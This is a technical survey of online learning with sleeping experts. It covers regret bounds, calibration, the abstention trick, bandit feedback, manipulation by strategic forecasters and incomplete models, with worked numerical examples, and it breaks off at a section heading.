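# Combining specialist predictors: regret, calibration and resistance to manipulation

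## What partial predictors are and what can go wrong when they are combined

Many predictors are good in some situations and poor, or silent, in others. Machine learning, statistics and economics all study how to combine several such predictors of the same kind of event into a single forecast that somebody can act on. Freund, Schapire and colleagues gave the problem a standard form in *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (1997). Their main example was sorting news articles into topics such as politics, weather and sports by the words in them. The vocabulary has about 100,000 words, but any one article contains only a few of them, so they attached a small predictor to each word and let it predict only when that word occurs.

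A predictor of electricity consumption can specialise in a season, in working days or in public holidays (V’yugin, 2018), and *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) applies the same scheme to temperature. Predictors can also be silent for practical reasons. *Putting Bayes to sleep* (Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth) mentions human forecasters who are unreachable or too expensive, and programs that run out of memory or take too long.

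An *expert* is any predictor whose output goes into the combination. It can be a person, a program or a model, and need not be competent. A *specialist*, also called a "sleeping expert", is an expert that may abstain. It is *awake* on rounds when it predicts and *asleep* on rounds when it abstains. The *aggregator* is the algorithm that combines the awake experts' predictions into one, and an expert's *weight* is the share of influence the aggregator currently gives it. Chiang and Wyeth, in *sleeping experts in the reflective solomonoff prior*, also use "incomplete models" for prediction rules that apply only in some contexts. Formally, an incomplete model is a hypothesis that fixes some features of the data and leaves the rest open.

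### The prediction game

Theorists treat the problem as a game in rounds. Each round in Freund and colleagues' version goes like this:

1. Some specialists wake and the rest stay asleep.
2. Each awake specialist gives a prediction.
3. The aggregator gives its own prediction.
4. The outcome arrives.
5. The aggregator and every awake specialist pay a loss. Sleepers pay nothing.

An imaginary adversary chooses everything except the aggregator's forecast. It picks which specialists wake, what they predict and, after seeing the forecast, what happens. Proofs use this adversary because a guarantee that holds against it holds for any sequence of events, whatever produced them. But because the adversary moves after the aggregator, it can make any forecast look bad. No aggregator can therefore be guaranteed a small loss, only a loss not much larger than some other predictor's.

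Two losses, log loss and the Brier score, come up repeatedly, and lower is better for both. *Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a forecast of 0.8 for rain has a loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so the same forecast scores 0.04 or 0.64. The two differ most when a forecaster gives probability 0 to something that then happens, in which case the Brier score is 1 and the log loss is infinite. Among public forecasting sites, GJOpen uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

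*Regret* is the aggregator's total loss minus that of a comparator, usually the best expert in hindsight. If the aggregator's total loss is 30 and the best expert's is 26, the regret is 4. Ideally, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average gap shrinks towards zero. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) opens with a toy example of this. Each round, an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, and the player guesses it and incurs the squared error as a loss. A player who always guesses the average of the past numbers has regret of at most 4 + 4 ln *T* after *T* rounds against the best fixed guess, whatever the adversary does. This bound is about 32 after a thousand rounds and 59 after a million, and the latter averages about 0.00006 a round.

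With specialists the usual comparison breaks down, since perhaps no expert was awake throughout. *Awake regret* counts only the rounds on which a given specialist was awake. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$R_i = \sum_{t\,:\,i\ \text{awake}} \big(\text{aggregator's loss}_t - \text{loss of expert } i_t\big).$$

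Suppose a holiday specialist is awake on 10 days of the year, and over those days its total loss is 2 while the aggregator's is 5. The aggregator's awake regret against this specialist is 3, and the other 355 days don't affect it. Keeping awake regret small against every specialist at once is hard because the aggregator has to do nearly as well as the holiday specialist on holidays and the winter specialist in winter, and some holidays fall in winter.

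*Calibration* needs no comparator. A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time, so 60 of every 100 events forecast at 0.6 happen. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that, since any single event either happens or doesn't, the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 appears in the count, roughly 60 events out of 100 against 90. A decision-maker can learn from calibrated forecasts how many events will happen, but not which ones.

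Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, illustrate the value of calibration with a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and going without it in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9. If the person knows the true probability of rain, the best policy is to carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 0.1. If the person has only a calibrated forecast, the best policy is still to carry it whenever the forecast is at least 0.1.

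However, Gopalan and Hu point out that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone anything new, by announcing the long-run average every day. An overall count can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.6 chance of rain on each of 100 days, 50 in winter and 50 in summer. It rains on 40 of the winter days and 20 of the summer ones. The total of 60 wet days matches the forecast, but the forecast is 20 percentage points too low in winter and 20 too high in summer. *Domain-wise calibration* requires forecasts to match the observed frequency within each named domain as well as overall, so this forecaster fails it.

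### Why 50% is not silence

An obvious way to fit a part-time expert into a full-time scheme is to fill the silences with 50%. This doesn't work.

Imagine a conjuror who repeatedly flips a coin and may be controlling how it lands. Joe understands what the conjuror does on odd-numbered flips, and always gives probability 0.9 to the side that comes up on those flips. Carl does equally well on even-numbered flips. Neither knows anything about the other's flips, so the aggregator enters 0.5 as his probability on those. It combines the two by Bayes' rule. Both men start with equal weight, and after each flip the aggregator multiplies each man's weight by his probability for the side that came up, then rescales the weights.

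On the first flip the mixture gives the right side a probability of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7. Joe has done better than Carl, so his weight rises to 0.64, but he knows nothing about the second flip. The mixture therefore gives the right side only 0.64 on that flip, and the probability it gives the two outcomes together is 0.7 × 0.64, or 0.45. Padded Joe gives the pair 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and padded Carl gives it 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so no weighting of the two can give anything else. After the second flip the weights are equal again and the cycle repeats, so the aggregator's predictions never improve.

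If each man instead sleeps outside his domain, Joe alone predicts the odd flips and Carl alone predicts the even ones, so the pair of outcomes gets probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The log loss is then 0.21 per pair of flips, compared with 0.80 for the padded version. After 100 pairs the totals are 21 and 80, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of flips.

A 50% forecast means that both sides are equally likely, so the aggregator lowers padded Joe's weight whenever Carl does better. Koolen and colleagues instead interpret abstaining as "go with the rest", so a sleeper counts as having predicted whatever the aggregator predicts. The aggregator's prediction is then an average that includes the sleepers' predictions, which in turn depend on the aggregator's, but the resulting equation has exactly one solution, the weighted average of the awake experts' predictions. Koolen and colleagues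 compare this to an election, where people who stay at home in effect endorse the vote of those who turn out. A sleeper keeps the same weight because it does neither better nor worse than the aggregator.

Another solution is to enlarge the set of hypotheses. With ten friends instead of two, choosing one friend for the odd flips and one, possibly the same one, for the even flips gives 100 hypotheses. One of them is Joe-then-Carl, which assigns probability 0.81 to each observed pair of outcomes, and ordinary Bayesian updating will shift the weight onto it. If all 100 hypotheses start with equal weight, the total log loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most ln 100, about 4.6, however long the game lasts.

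The pairs solve the accuracy problem but square the number of hypotheses. Three domains would cube it, and even with two, 100,000 word-predictors would form ten billion pairs. Splitting each of the ten friends into an odd-flip specialist and an even-flip specialist takes only 20 specialists. This reduction is a large part of the appeal of specialists for Freund and colleagues, who use small sets of them in place of sets of experts too large to compute with. The split assumes that somebody already knows the division between odd and even flips is the one that matters.

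### Accuracy, calibration and manipulation

The padded coin forecasts are a case of *lost accuracy*, where the predictors had the relevant knowledge but the combination failed to use it. This is easy to miss in practice because an aggregator can do well on average over all rounds while doing badly on a small domain. Sun and colleagues start from the same concern about prediction models that are accurate overall but poor on particular subpopulations.

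An aggregator can *lose calibration* even when it has low regret and every expert it draws on is calibrated. For example, it may assign a probability of 0.7 to events that happen 80% of the time. Calibration can also fail locally, as with the rain forecaster above, whose forecasts match the frequency of rain overall but not in any single season.

Both of these can happen when all the experts are honest, but *manipulation* requires an expert with a purpose. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) compares mistaken and adversarial experts in experiments where a learning program watches data from an expert. Both kinds of expert sometimes show the result of a truly optimal action. The rest of the time, the mistaken expert shows the result of some other action picked at random, while the adversarial one shows what would have been optimal in a different world. At worst, the mistaken expert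 gave the learner no help, but an adversarial expert that seldom showed the truth left the learner worse off than one with no expert.

An expert can manipulate by *misreporting a belief*. The standard defence is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. Under the Brier score, which is proper, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.25 if she exaggerates to 0.9. But a proper scoring rule protects the aggregator only from experts who care about their own score. An expert who wants a larger weight than a rival, or wants to move the final forecast, may gain by misreporting. An aggregator is *incentive-compatible* if each expert still does best by reporting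 its true belief, and a proper scoring rule alone doesn't guarantee that.

Only specialists can *choose when to speak*. An expert that sleeps through a round incurs no loss and keeps its weight, so it can pick the rounds that suit it. It gains little from easy questions, because Bayes' rule changes the weights only when the awake experts' predictions differ. It gains more by waking when the others are about to predict badly. An expert can also do harm by staying asleep when it has important information, and awake regret doesn't measure this harm because it excludes the rounds when the expert is asleep.

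The remaining kind is *building trust in order to exploit it*. Suppose two experts start with equal weight. For ten rounds, the first assigns probability 0.9 to the actual outcome and the second assigns 0.6, which leaves the first with 98% of the weight. In the eleventh round, the first assigns only 0.01 to the actual outcome, while the second still assigns 0.6. The aggregator therefore assigns it 0.02 and has a log loss of 3.9, compared with 0.5 for the second expert. Yet over all eleven rounds, the aggregator's regret against the second expert is only 0.02, because its lower loss in the first ten rounds nearly offsets its higher loss in the eleventh. This does little harm if every round matters equally, but the harm can be serious despite the low regret if the eleventh round matters far more than the others.

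### Weighting and routing

So far the aggregator has blended all the experts that are awake. The simplest blend is the *linear pool*, a weighted average of probabilities. For example, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 with weights 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.82. A *router* instead selects one or a few experts for each input, usually by a rule learned from data. In *deferral*, a closely related method, a model passes an input to another model or a person instead of answering it.

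Routing sets an expert's influence by the input, whereas Bayesian weighting sets it by the expert's record. In the coin game, a router that has learned to send odd flips to Joe and even flips to Carl assigns each pair of outcomes a probability of 0.81, the same as the sleeping scheme. If it has learned the reverse rule, it sends each man only flips he knows nothing about, and the probability falls to 0.25.

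Routing can gain more than a fixed blend, but it can also lose more. The best-known example is mixture-of-experts models. In *Peirce in the Machine*, Rushing (2025) observes that these models often outperform Bayesian methods, even though Bayesian methods have stronger guarantees. He attributes this to the wider range of functions that mixture-of-experts models can represent.

The distinction also matters for manipulation. A specialist may decide when to predict, but a router chooses which experts to use, so an expert can gain influence only by getting the router to choose it.

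### What each kind of evidence can settle

A worst-case theorem covers every possible sequence of events, including adversarial ones. It bounds the gap between the aggregator and a comparator, so the theorem can hold even if every expert predicts badly on public holidays and the aggregator does too. Statistical theorems assume instead that the data come from some probability distribution, so they can describe how a pool of calibrated forecasts behaves in the long run. Game-theoretic theorems add an assumption about what the experts want and know. Of the three kinds, only these bear directly on honesty, but their guarantees no longer apply if the assumption about motives is wrong.

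Field tests show whether the gains hold on real weather or news, but they are weak evidence about manipulation because a recorded dataset doesn't react to the aggregator. Orabona makes the same point about testing in general, noting that fixed datasets are not adversarial and that Adam, an optimisation algorithm, turned out to fail on particular sequences of losses. Experiments on learned routers cover systems that often lack useful theorems, but their results apply mainly to the models and inputs tested.

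## Worst-case theorems: regret when experts may abstain

A small change to Bayes' rule is enough to keep awake regret low against every specialist at once. Freund and colleagues call the resulting algorithm SBayes. It uses log loss, and it starts by giving the specialists weights that add up to 1. Each round then goes like this:

1. The aggregator rescales the awake specialists' weights to add up to 1 and forecasts the weighted average of their probabilities.
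2. The outcome arrives.
3. The aggregator takes each awake specialist's weight from before the rescaling, multiplies it by the probability the specialist gave to the outcome, and divides it by the probability the aggregator itself gave.
4. Sleepers keep the weights they had.

Suppose three specialists have weight 1/3 each. Two are awake and give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, so SBayes forecasts 0.7. If it rains, the first specialist's weight becomes 1/3 × 0.9/0.7 = 0.429, the second's becomes 1/3 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.238, and the sleeping specialist's stays at 0.333. If it stays dry, the two awake specialists' weights become 0.111 and 0.556. Either way, their combined weight remains two-thirds, so weight moves only among awake specialists.

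### Why the regret stays bounded

In the rainy round, the first specialist's weight grew by a factor of 0.9/0.7, whose natural logarithm is 0.25. That is also the difference between the aggregator's log loss, 0.36, and the specialist's, 0.11. The two quantities are equal in every round because log loss is the negative logarithm of a probability. Summed over all rounds, the awake regret against a specialist therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of its final weight to its initial weight. No weight can exceed 1, so the awake regret against specialist *i* is at most ln(1/*p*), where *p* is its initial weight. With 1,000 equally weighted specialists, this bound is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however long the game lasts.

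Freund and colleagues prove something more general, in which the comparator is a fixed mixture of specialists. Let *u* be any set of weights that add up to 1, chosen in hindsight, and let *u*(*E*) be the part of that weight which belongs to the specialists awake in round *t*, the set *E*. Write ℓ for losses and *p*₁ for the initial weights. Their Theorem 1 is

$$\sum_t u(E_t)\,\ell_t \;\le\; \sum_t \sum_{i\in E_t} u_i\,\ell_{t,i} \;+\; \mathrm{RE}(u\,\|\,p_1), \qquad \mathrm{RE}(u\,\|\,p)=\sum_i u_i \ln\frac{u_i}{p_i}.$$

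The last term is the *relative entropy*, a measure of how far the weights *p* are from *u*. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The proof follows its fall from round to round:

$$\mathrm{RE}(u\,\|\,p_t)-\mathrm{RE}(u\,\|\,p_{t+1})=\sum_i u_i\ln\frac{p_{t+1,i}}{p_{t,i}}=u(E_t)\,\ell_t-\sum_{i\in E_t}u_i\,\ell_{t,i}.$$

Sleepers add nothing to the middle sum because their weights don't change, and each awake specialist adds *u* times the difference between the aggregator's loss and its own. Over the whole game, the relative entropy between the mixture's weights and the aggregator's therefore falls by the aggregator's excess loss over the mixture. The relative entropy starts at RE(*u* ‖ *p*₁) and cannot go below zero, so the excess loss cannot exceed that starting value. Putting all of *u* on one specialist recovers the bound of ln(1/*p*).

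The theorem also gives a bound for the 20 specialists in the coin game that matches the earlier bound for the 100 pairs of friends, which was ln 100, or about 4.6. Let *u* put half its weight on odd-flip Joe and half on even-flip Carl. The relative entropy is then ln 10. Exactly half of *u*'s weight is awake on every flip, so dividing by one half gives 2 ln 10, which equals ln 100.

Freund and colleagues apply the same reasoning to much larger problems. Suppose a program predicts each bit of a sequence from the five bits before it. There are 32 possible contexts, and so about 4.3 billion lookup tables. Sixty-four specialists can replace these tables, one for each combination of context and predicted bit. Only two specialists are awake in any round, and the loss bound is the same as with the full set of tables. To handle a best expert that changes over time, they create a specialist for each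 expert and each interval of rounds. There are infinitely many of these specialists, but the algorithm needs to store only one number per original expert, and nobody has to specify the number of changes in advance.

The proof makes no assumptions about how the awake set is chosen. An adversary may choose it each round after seeing the current weights, and the aggregator doesn't need to know the awake sets in advance. The bound therefore covers an expert that predicts only when doing so benefits it, although bounded regret doesn't rule out harm on the rounds that matter most.

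The guarantee is weak for specialists that are seldom awake. A regret of 6.9 is negligible if one of the 1,000 is awake for 10,000 rounds, but if it is awake for only ten, the bound allows an average of 0.69 a round, so the aggregator may give the actual outcomes only half the probability that the specialist gave them. Starting a specialist with a tenth of the total weight reduces its bound to 2.3, but leaves less weight for the others and raises their bounds.

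### Letting sleepers follow the aggregator

The argument extends beyond log loss. Freund and colleagues convert an algorithm for always-awake experts into one for specialists by rescaling the awake specialists' weights, applying the ordinary update, and then scaling the results so that the awake group's total weight is unchanged. The loss bound still holds if its original proof tracked relative entropy in the way shown above. They apply this method to absolute and squared error.

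Chernov and Vovk (2018) derive a similar algorithm in a different way in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, first published in 2009. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, credit them with the idea of treating a sleeping expert as if it agreed with the aggregator, and call this the "abstention trick". Koolen and colleagues also use it. A sleeping expert's loss then equals the aggregator's, so the rounds it sleeps through add nothing to the regret. Ordinary regret over the whole game therefore equals awake regret, and a one-line argument extends any bound proved for always-awake experts to experts that sleep.

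Kalnishkan (2014), in *Sleeping Experts in On-line Prediction*, shows that the trick also works outside log loss. The derivation needs a property called mixability. A loss is mixable at rate η if, for any weighted set of predictions, the aggregator can find a single prediction γ such that, whatever the outcome,

$$e^{-\eta\,\text{loss}(\gamma)} \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i\, e^{-\eta\,\text{loss}(\gamma_i)}.$$

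If the sleepers predict γ, each of their terms on the right is a multiple of the left-hand side. Subtracting those terms from both sides and dividing by the awake experts' total weight leaves the same inequality for the awake experts alone, with their weights rescaled. The aggregator can satisfy this inequality without knowing anything about the sleepers.

The awake regret against a specialist of initial weight *p* is then at most ln(1/*p*)/η. Log loss is mixable at rate η = 1 and the Brier score at η = 2, so for 1,000 specialists with equal initial weights the bounds are 6.9 and 3.5. The Brier bound requires a more elaborate way of combining forecasts than a weighted average. With a weighted average, the rate that Mourtada and Maillard give for squared error on forecasts between 0 and 1 is only 1/2, and the bound rises to 13.8.

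Under losses other than log loss, sleeping has a small side effect when the aggregator uses weighted averages. Mourtada and Maillard show that a sleeper's share of the total weight can then rise during a round but never fall.

The device also lets the aggregator add an expert that didn't exist when the game began. The aggregator treats the newcomer as having slept until now, and gives it the weight it would have if it had copied the aggregator's predictions from the start. If every expert gets the same prior weight, the regret against each one since its arrival is at most ln *M*/η, where *M* is the number of experts that have joined so far. The aggregator doesn't have to know *M* in advance.

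Chernov and Vovk prove their own version with a method called defensive forecasting. For each expert, they compute *e* to the power of η times the regret so far, and they let *Q* be the average over the *N* experts. *Q* starts at 1. They show that in every round some forecast keeps *Q* from rising, whichever outcome occurs. Since *Q* is an average of *N* positive numbers and stays at or below 1, none of the numbers can exceed *N*, so no regret can exceed ln *N*/η.

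This proof works even if each expert has its own loss function, as long as every loss function is mixable and proper. A sleeper can then be treated as an expert whose loss function is zero in the rounds it sits out. An aggregator can also guarantee low regret under two scores at once by entering every expert twice, once under each score. With 1,000 experts, a single series of forecasts guarantees a regret of at most 7.6 in log loss and 3.8 in Brier score.

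### Competing with the best ordering

An aggregator can have tiny awake regret against everyone and still miss an obvious way to combine the experts. Take three forecasters:

- A is awake on odd rounds and gives the outcome a probability of 0.9.
- B is always awake. It gives the outcome 0.9 on even rounds but only 0.1 on odd ones.
- C is awake on even rounds and always says 0.5.

The rule "use A if A is awake, otherwise B" gives the outcome probability 0.9 in every round. SBayes doesn't end up following this rule, because B loses much of its weight on each odd round and regains only part of it on the next even round. B's weight therefore shrinks towards zero, and SBayes ends up following C on even rounds. After 100 pairs of rounds, SBayes has lost about 59 more than the simple rule. Its awake regret against each forecaster is still below ln 3 (about 1.1), but its regret against B is that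 low only because B does so badly on odd rounds.

Neu and Valko (2026), in *Online combinatorial optimization with stochastic decision sets and adversarial losses*, trace the stronger benchmark to Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma. This benchmark is a fixed ranking of all the experts, chosen in hindsight, that follows the highest-ranked awake expert in each round. *Ordering regret* is the aggregator's total loss minus that of the best such ranking. Unlike a single specialist, a ranking gives a forecast whenever at least one expert is awake.

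An aggregator could in principle achieve low ordering regret by treating every ranking of the experts as an expert and running Bayes' rule on them. Ten experts have about 3.6 million rankings, but the log-loss bound would still be quite good because it depends on the natural logarithm of that number, which is only 15.1. However, the aggregator would have to keep a weight for each ranking, and for 1,000 experts the number of rankings has 2,568 digits.

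Kanade and Steinke found evidence that no efficient algorithm can achieve low ordering regret when an adversary picks both the awake sets and the losses. They showed that such an algorithm would also yield an efficient way to learn formulas such as "(cold and wet) or (dark and windy)" from labelled examples, which researchers had long sought without success. This reduction makes an efficient algorithm unlikely but does not rule it out.

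The difficulty goes away if availability is random. Neu and Valko (first presented in 2014, reposted in 2026) assume that each round's awake set is drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, while the adversary still chooses the losses. Their comparator is more flexible than a ranking because it may pick a different expert for every possible awake set.

The main problem is that the aggregator cannot observe what a sleeping expert's loss would have been. The solution is to reuse the expert's last observed loss until it wakes again. If an expert is awake one round in five, each observed loss counts about five times on average, which makes up for the missing ones. The regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, *T*, and is smaller when every expert is awake reasonably often.

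If the aggregator sees only the loss of the expert it chose, Neu and Valko's bound rises to the order of *T*^(2/3). Saha, Gaillard and Valko brought this back to order √*T* in *Improved Sleeping Bandits with Stochastic Actions Sets and Adversarial Rewards* (2020), though with a factor of *K*² for *K* experts. The known lower bound is of order √(*KT*), so the dependence on *K* might be improvable, although the growth in *T* is already optimal.

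The problem is also tractable when experts can only drop out and never return. *Dying Experts* (2019) gives efficient algorithms for this case with the best possible ordering regret. Many rankings of the experts become equivalent, so the aggregator has fewer distinct rankings to compete with.

Random availability is a reasonable model of a broken sensor. It poorly fits a winter specialist, which is awake for months in a row, and it rules out by assumption an expert that chooses when to predict. For such an expert, awake regret is the benchmark an aggregator can meet. Splitting B into an odd-round and an even-round specialist, as in the coin game, would recover some of what awake regret misses.

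### Rates for bounded losses and hidden losses

The logarithmic bounds above rely on mixability. Some losses don't have it, such as the chance of making a mistake in a yes-or-no decision. For losses that lie between 0 and 1 but may have no other useful structure, Sun and colleagues state an awake regret bound of order

$$\sqrt{T_i\,(\ln N+\ln\ln T)},$$

where *T*ᵢ is the number of rounds on which specialist *i* was awake. Leaving constants aside, take 1,000 specialists, a million rounds and a specialist that was awake for 10,000 of them. The bound is about 309, or 0.03 a round. For one awake on 100 rounds it is about 31, or 0.31 a round. The total number of rounds hardly matters because it enters only through a double logarithm.

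*Second-order bounds* improve on this by replacing the count of awake rounds with the sum of squared differences between the aggregator's loss and the specialist's. If the two losses differ by 0.1 on each of the 10,000 rounds, the sum is 100 and the bound falls from 309 to 31. The version in *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* depends on the distance between the specialist's forecast and the aggregator's, so a specialist that mostly agrees with the aggregator adds little to the bound, even if it is always awake.

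The improvement is larger when one specialist is reliably better than the others. Suppose the second-order bound on the regret *R* is *C* times the square root of the sum of squares. If the specialist beats every other awake expert by an average of 0.1, any weight the aggregator gives to those experts adds to the regret. The sum of squares is then at most about 10*R*, so *R* ≤ *C*√(10*R*), which gives *R* ≤ 10*C*². The regret therefore stops growing with the number of awake rounds, apart from the double logarithm inside *C*.

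Sun and colleagues work out when this reasoning holds for data drawn from a fixed distribution, where specialists stand for groups of people or cases. A specialist must be ahead not only on average over its whole group but also within each smaller region where that group overlaps with others. One algorithm gets the fast rate in the groups that meet this condition and keeps the slower rate elsewhere, without requiring those groups to be identified in advance.

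All these results assume that the aggregator observes every awake expert's loss. Often it observes only the loss of the expert it chose, as when someone sends a question to one adviser and never hears the others' answers. Theorists call this *bandit feedback*, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler sees only what the machine he played paid. The usual remedy is to divide each observed loss by the probability of choosing that expert. If the aggregator picks an expert with probability 0.1 and observes a loss of 0.5, it records 5 for that expert, and it records 0 on rounds when it picks someone else. The recorded losses are correct on average but much noisier than the actual losses.

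Nguyen and Mehta (2024), in *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits*, prove an expected awake regret of order √(*TA* ln *K*) in this setting, where *T* is the number of rounds, *K* is the number of experts and *A* is the largest number awake in any round. The adversary controls both the awake sets and the losses. No algorithm can do better than order √(*TA*), so the bound is within a factor of order √(ln *K*) of the best possible. The best earlier bound was larger by a factor of *K*. With 1,000 experts, at most ten awake at once and 100,000 rounds, the new bound is about 2,600, again ignoring constants. The earlier bound is about 2.6 million, which guarantees nothing because the total loss cannot exceed 100,000.

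However, this bound grows with the length of the whole game, not with the time a given specialist was awake. Nguyen and Mehta show that this is unavoidable. Suppose one expert is always awake and has small losses, while many others each wake for one short stretch and usually do badly. To keep its regret against the first expert low, the aggregator cannot try every expert that wakes, so in at least one stretch it probably never tries the expert that has just woken. If that expert happens to be excellent, the aggregator doesn't detect this, and its regret against it grows in proportion to the time that expert is awake.

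The construction needs a number of experts that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Within those limits, it applies to every algorithm with the best possible overall rate. An aggregator that sees every expert's loss can guarantee low regret against a specialist that is awake for 1,000 rounds in a million, but with bandit feedback it may have to give up that guarantee.

### When every awake expert is wrong

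Regret compares the aggregator only with the experts it has. Suppose only three holiday specialists are awake on 100 holidays, and each time all three give a probability of 0.1 to an event that then happens. SBayes also forecasts 0.1, because it averages their forecasts. Its total log loss is 230, whereas forecasting 0.5 every time would have given a loss of 69. Yet its awake regret against each of the three specialists is zero. When every specialist is asleep, the theorems allow any forecast, because there is no expert to compare it with.

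One precaution is to add another specialist that wakes on holidays and always predicts 0.5. Unlike filling in 0.5 whenever an expert abstains, this leaves the other experts' records unchanged. Adding one expert to 1,000 raises the general bound by only 0.001, and it guarantees that the aggregator's log loss on those 100 holidays is at most about 76. But it only prevents the aggregator from doing much worse than predicting 0.5 every time, and it can't make up for information that all the experts lack.

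*Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) studies yes-or-no predictions in which the aggregator may abstain but the experts answer every time. A mistake has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a fixed loss *c*, which is less than 1/2. The algorithm gives less weight to experts who have made more mistakes. If the answer with more weight behind it has a share *s* of the total, the algorithm abstains with probability 2(1 − *s*) and otherwise gives that answer. It therefore always answers when the experts are unanimous and always abstains when the weight is evenly split.

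For example, if 80% of the weight is on "yes", the algorithm abstains with probability 0.4 and predicts "yes" with probability 0.6. If abstaining incurs a loss of 0.4, its expected loss is 0.16 when "yes" is right and 0.76 when "yes" is wrong. An algorithm that cannot abstain, and predicts "yes" with probability 0.8, would have expected losses of 0.20 and 0.80. The option to abstain therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.04 in both cases.

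These savings are largest when the experts' weight is evenly split, which is also when the aggregator has the most to lose by not yet knowing whom to trust. Neu and Zhivotovskiy show that they fully cover the part of the regret that would otherwise grow with time. The expected regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{2(1-2c)}.$$

With 1,000 experts and a loss of 0.4 for each abstention, the regret bound is about 17, however many rounds there are. If the loss for abstaining is 0.49, just below the expected loss of 0.5 from a random guess, the bound is about 173. Without abstention, the standard bound after a million rounds is about 1,860. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor when the loss for abstaining is between 1/4 and 1/2.

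The aggregator has to choose at random. Suppose one expert always says "yes", another always says "no", and the adversary can predict what a deterministic aggregator will do. The adversary makes every answer the aggregator gives wrong, and when the aggregator abstains, picks the outcome that favours whichever expert will finish with the better record. If the aggregator answers on all of 1,000 rounds, it makes 1,000 mistakes, while the better expert makes at most 500. If it abstains every time, with a loss of 0.4 per abstention, it loses 400 and the better expert loses nothing. Mixing the two doesn't help, since an aggregator that abstains on half the rounds loses 700, while the better expert loses at most 500. In general, over *T* rounds with a loss of *c* per abstention, the adversary can force a deterministic aggregator to have a regret of at least *cT*/2. If the aggregator randomises,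 the adversary knows the probabilities but not the actual choice, so it cannot make every answer wrong.

Abstention helps much more when experts disagree than when they are all ignorant. The three holiday specialists are all wrong but agree with each other, so this aggregator would never abstain on those days. To abstain when all the awake experts agree, it would need outside evidence that they are unreliable, such as their past error rate on holidays.

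The constant bound also depends on the aggregator seeing the outcome after it abstains. Neu and Zhivotovskiy contrast their model with earlier work by Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, where experts can also abstain but the outcome stays hidden whenever the aggregator abstains. The regret guarantee in that work still grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and Neu and Zhivotovskiy leave open whether a better guarantee is possible.

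## Theorems about idealised reasoners with incomplete models

An expert can know something about the next outcome without knowing enough to give a full forecast. Suppose every symbol is 0, 1, 2 or 3. One expert knows only that the next symbol will be odd, and another knows only that it will be at least 2. Together they know that it will be 3. But a specialist has to give a complete set of probabilities whenever it is awake, so the first might split its forecast evenly between 1 and 3, and the second between 2 and 3. SBayes then gives 3 a probability of 0.5. Both experts give 3 the same probability in every round, so their weights never change and the forecast never improves. After 1,000 rounds the aggregator's log loss is 693, yet its awake regret against each expert is zero.

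In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) lets an expert leave open whatever it doesn't know. Kosoy defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations, where "convex" means that every mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The model "the next symbol is odd" contains every distribution that gives 1 and 3 a total probability of 1, however they divide it. Another of Kosoy's examples is a sensor with three possible readings that has a 0.3 probability of showing a random reading instead of the true one. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is measuring, and the model sets no other constraints.

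Sleeping experts are a special case of incomplete models, at least for predicting the next observation. A specialist that is awake only on odd-numbered rounds corresponds to the set of all distributions that match its forecasts on those rounds and are unconstrained on the others. The reverse doesn't hold, because no schedule of waking and sleeping can express "1 or 3, in unknown proportions".

### Convergence to every true model

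Bayesian forecasting usually assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, which requires the world to be simpler than the forecaster. Regret bounds don't require this assumption, but Kosoy points out that they usually cover only short-term forecasts. Incomplete models fall between the two, allowing the world to be arbitrarily complex as long as one of the forecaster's models describes some simple features of it.

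The list can be infinite, provided that it is countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Kosoy proves that a single forecaster exists for the whole list such that, for every true model *M* on it,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} d_n(F_n, M_n)=0$$

with probability 1. Here *F*ₙ is the forecast after *n* observations, and *M*ₙ is the set of distributions that the model still allows after them. The distance *d*ₙ is the largest difference in expected value, over a class of smooth and bounded bets, between the forecast and the nearest distribution in the set. It has to give more weight to the near future as time goes on. Otherwise the growing stretch of shared past would shrink the distance to zero for any forecaster, however bad.

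When several incomplete models are true at once, the forecast converges to all of them. In the opening example, the probabilities of an odd symbol and of a symbol of at least 2 both tend to 1, so the probability of 3 must also tend to 1.

Kosoy's main example is a sequence of bits, numbered from 0, in which each odd-numbered bit copies the one before it. The even-numbered bits can follow any pattern or none. The forecaster learns to give the copying rule a probability close to 1, including for pairs a fixed number of rounds ahead. It can therefore be almost certain that two future bits will match even when it cannot predict either one.

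An adversary may choose everything that the true model leaves open, even after seeing the forecasts. However, the theorem applies only to true models, so it gives no guarantee for the copying rule if that rule fails even once. By contrast, the bound for SBayes covers bad specialists as well as good ones.

### Prices that the gamblers cannot beat

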